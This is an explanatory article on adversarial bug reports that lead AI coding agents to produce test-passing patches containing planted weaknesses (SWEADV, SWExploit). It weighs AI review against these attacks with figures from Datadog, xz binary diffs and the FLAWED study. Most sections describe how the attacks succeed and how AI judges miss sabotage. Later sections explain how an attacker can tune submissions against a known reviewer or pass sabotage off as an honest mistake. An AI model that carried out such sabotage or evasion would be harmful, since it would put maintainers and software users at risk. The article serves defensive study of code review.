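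An attack counted as a success only if the patch passed the tests and contained the weakness, connected to code that would run. The researchers tried a small open-source agent with three models. The attack succeeded 52.5% of the time with GPT-5 Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R, an average of 51.7%. Many of the failures were patches that failed the tests. A project that relied on tests alone would merge every patch that passed, and roughly three-quarters of those contained the weakness.

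The idea came from an earlier attack, SWExploit. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) reported that up to 91% of an agent's correct patches contained the planted weakness, but that agent fixed only 11% of the bugs. With a better model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent fixed 48%, and 78% of its correct patches were vulnerable. Having a model reword the reports first to remove the manipulation barely helped. SWExploit tailored each report to the agent it attacked, whereas the SWEADV reports are the same for every agent.

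The 51.7% comes from reports that Trad and colleagues kept only after they had worked on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker's first attempt would do worse, although an attacker could filter reports in the same way. The planted code also takes its instructions from settings on the victim's machine, so the attacker would need some other way to change those settings. That makes it much less useful than the xz backdoor, which worked over the network. The study also involved no human reviewers.

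A stronger model offered no obvious protection. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models, and it produced a working but sabotaged patch for 85.4% of them. They suggest that better models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully, but this test cannot show that, since it used only reports that had already fooled the other three.

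### The case for AI review

A maintainer who read the astropy patch would probably ask why a fix to a calculation needed to run commands. Supporters of AI review argue that a model can read patches when no maintainer has the time. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, credits AI with patience, speed and scale that an unaided person can no longer match (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026).

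Engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, make the same argument from experience. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, write that the company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and that models do not tire of reading them. Their system examines every diff and explains why it flags a change as malicious. They report that it raises false alarms on 0.03% of harmless changes and caught every malicious commit in a collection drawn from known attacks on npm packages. They do not give its recall, the share of all malicious changes it catches, but their other figures imply at least 87% if those figures all come from the same test.

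Datadog later added a second stage. A cheap model screens everything, and a stronger one investigates whatever the first flags, checking details such as the author's history and any commits that someone quietly reversed. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this cut false alarms on 690 test changes from 17 to none. The system also caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages and flagged a compromised release of the node-ipc package within five minutes.

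AI review can also cover material that doesn't appear in source diffs. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compared the compiled xz library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier, clean one. GPT-5 classified the new version as malicious and ranked the sabotaged functions as the most suspicious of the 79 that differed. Such a check covers the code that users will run, so it could expose an addition that exists only in a release archive. However, the attack was famous by the time of the test, and the model may have recognised it.

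Automated checks are also easy to repeat, and repeated runs can catch backdoors that a single run misses. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested Lily, which is a fuzzing tool like OSS-Fuzz rather than a language model. It looks for backdoors by feeding programs unusual inputs. Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on sabotaged commits and 83% of runs on sabotaged releases. Over 20 runs, it caught all 63 backdoors at least once.

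If a project's maintainers have stopped reading patches, the alternative to AI review may be no review. In that case, even an imperfect AI reviewer that reads every patch would be a clear improvement.

### What AI reviewers missed

Trad and colleagues also tested whether automated checks would stop the sabotaged patches. Static analysis, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, classified 39.4% of patches correctly. Models given the patch and the static-analysis results averaged 55.4%, and models also given the bug report averaged 65.9%. The best of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

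These figures measure accuracy, which counts harmless patches correctly passed as well as malicious ones caught. Recall, the share of malicious patches caught, matters more here, because a reviewer that approved everything would be 99.99% accurate if one patch in 10,000 were malicious. The study gives recall only for the static-analysis tools. Semgrep flagged between 32% and 40% of the successful attacks, and Bandit between 10% and 13%. For Sonnet 4.6, the published scores imply only that recall was at least about 70%.

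Datadog probably got much better results both because the attacks were easier to detect and because its system was better. The real attacks that Lamb and colleagues describe hid commands in encoded text or sent passwords to an outside address, which looks suspicious to anyone who reads the code, while the SWEADV weaknesses resemble ordinary helper functions. Datadog's engineers also spent six months improving their system's instructions and data, whereas the judges in the SWEADV study worked from a general prompt and could not run the code.

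The same judge's accuracy could vary widely between attacks. Given the report and the patch, Sonnet 4.6 was 98.1% accurate on the SWExploit attacks but only 75.8% accurate on SWEADV. A catch rate measured on past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often a reviewer would catch an attacker who has studied it.

In 359 of the 600 misses that Trad and colleagues examined, the judge treated the planted code as part of a normal fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which an attacker has no reason to provide. One patch added an option to skip certain checks and also saved fingerprints of the machine's passwords and keys to disk. The judge accepted the option as a reasonable feature and overlooked the code that saved the fingerprints.

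In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in open-source network programs and gave models only the compiled files. In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that ran an attacker's commands, but assumed it was a legitimate feature and did not check where the commands came from. Like the Anaconda maintainer, it accepted a plausible explanation, but one it had come up with itself.

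Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors in that test, and the models as a group raised false alarms on 28% of clean files. In later results on the benchmark's page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, one version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms. Compiled code is much harder to read than a diff, so models would probably do better than this when reviewing patches.

All the models in these tests are well behind the best models of late 2026, and one of the SWEADV judges, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The top score on Quesma's benchmark rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Current models would probably catch more of the same attacks, but attackers can also use current models.

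### How much a second reviewer adds

If malicious patches are rare, most of an AI reviewer's alarms could be false. Suppose that one patch in 10,000 is malicious, and that the reviewer catches 90% of malicious patches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate of sabotage. Among a million patches, 100 would be malicious. The reviewer would catch 90 of them and miss 10, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless patches, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real.

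AI review would still reduce the work, because a person who checked every alarm would read about 10,000 patches instead of a million. The greater danger is that the person stops looking carefully after a hundred false alarms. With Datadog's false-alarm rate of 0.03% and recall of 87%, the same million patches would produce about 300 false alarms and 87 real ones, and a person could take those alarms seriously.

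The share of a tool's alerts that are real depends as much on how rare sabotage is as on how good the tool is. *MalTotal* (2026) reports a scan of about 120,000 code repositories for malicious code. The tool flagged 1,553, and human experts dismissed 502 of those as false alarms. Malicious code was fairly common in that sample. If only one repository in 10,000 had been malicious, there would have been about 12 real finds alongside the same 502 false alarms.

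If the project adds a second AI reviewer with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, the benefit depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same patches and on what the project does when they disagree. The table assumes that their false alarms are independent.

| Reviewers, per million patches | Malicious patches missed (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | about 10,000 |
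| Two, either can stop a patch, independent misses | 1 | about 19,900 |
| Two, either can stop a patch, half of misses shared | 5 | about 19,900 |
| Two, either can stop a patch, all misses shared | 10 | about 19,900 |
| Two, both must object, independent misses | 19 | about 100 |

If both reviewers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds only false alarms. The last row resembles Datadog's two-stage design, in which the second model reviews only what the first has flagged. This removes false alarms very effectively but cannot catch an attack that the first model passed. Doutre and colleagues recognise this problem and compensate by making the first stage flag changes more readily.

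In one small example from the xz test, GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model, summarised the differences between the two versions of the library and then judged its own summary harmless. It flagged the attack when given GPT-5's summary, and GPT-5 flagged it from either summary. A project that used the same model to describe and approve a patch could therefore miss an attack that a different pairing would catch.

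Running the same reviewer again helps only when misses are partly due to chance. Lily's lowest catch rate on commits was 65%, for one program. If its runs were independent, all three of three runs would miss the backdoor about 4% of the time. But if a model has learned to treat a certain kind of helper function as normal, it may approve that function on every run.

The arithmetic also uses a fixed catch rate, which fits accidental bugs better than sabotage. An attacker who can use the same reviewer can try different versions of an attack in private and submit only one that passes. A reviewer with 90% recall on a test set might catch almost nothing from that attacker. Keeping the choice of reviewer secret would make this harder, though many open-source projects configure their tools in public.

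### Why sabotage can pass for a mistake

Even a reviewer who finds a weakness in an AI patch may take it for an honest error, because such errors are common. In the FLAWED study, described in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 to fix six recently disclosed flaws that needed changes in several places. It analysed 6,080 of the resulting patches, and only 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour in the program, and 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both.

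More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often blocked certain characters in a user's input but kept the unsafe component that processed it. A correct fix would have replaced that component. These patches stopped the known attack, but a differently worded input might still get through. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

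The share of clean fixes was 31% when the researchers gave the models correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% when the information was wrong. A dishonest reporter might therefore be able to keep a flaw open by giving a confident but wrong explanation, without ever requesting a weakness, and the patch would contain nothing that looked malicious.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out serious problems with the study. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and their grades matched the researchers' only about two-thirds of the time. For a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail, 248 patches contained the same off-by-one error (a miscount by one), and the graders caught it in 24. The blog's charge of disinformation is excessive, since its evidence comes from 1Password's own paper, but its criticism of the grading is sound.

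The 24 out of 248 is not a fair measure of what AI reviewers can do, because the researchers had told the graders to treat the Linux maintainers' fix as correct. That fix contained the same error, which the maintainers corrected in their next commit. Since experienced maintainers made the same mistake that appeared in hundreds of AI patches, an attacker's deliberate version would have looked just like an honest mistake.

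The 26% figure for clean fixes would be too high if the graders missed errors. It could also be too low. In an October 2026 update, 1Password acknowledged that its default settings, cost limits and sometimes incorrect guidance may have held the models back. The six flaws were also harder to fix than most.

A reviewer can reject a patch without knowing why it contains a weakness. Asking whether the code is safe, rather than whether it is malicious, would catch both mistakes and sabotage without inviting the error in those 161 cases where the judge looked for stated intent. But a project that treats every weakness as an accident will not investigate the bug report or the model that wrote the patch, and the attacker can try again.

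In a reply included in 1Password's update, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running them as well as inspecting them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers given models' current abilities.

Running a patched program is a better way to check whether an attack still works than reading the patch, but trying one attack is not enough. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that keeps attacking a program after an AI has patched it. In 41% of runs, a patch stopped the attack that had revealed the flaw, but a later attack reached the same flaw by another route. Planted weaknesses are even harder to find this way. SWExploit puts them in a branch that runs only on a particular input, which ordinary tests never supply. Fuzzing might find the branch, as Lily did with other backdoors, but a person who read the diff would at least see that it existed.

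In the OpenSSF guide, Aniszczyk and colleagues also advise maintainers to "Trust, but verify" a model's output before merging it. They estimate that a vulnerability report can take a developer one to eight hours to review, and to save some of that time, they ask people who report flaws to include a proposed patch and test cases. This is sensible advice for honest reporters, but a dishonest one could then supply the bug report, the fix and the tests used to judge it. If a project relies on tests to judge AI patches, someone other than the reporter should write those tests.
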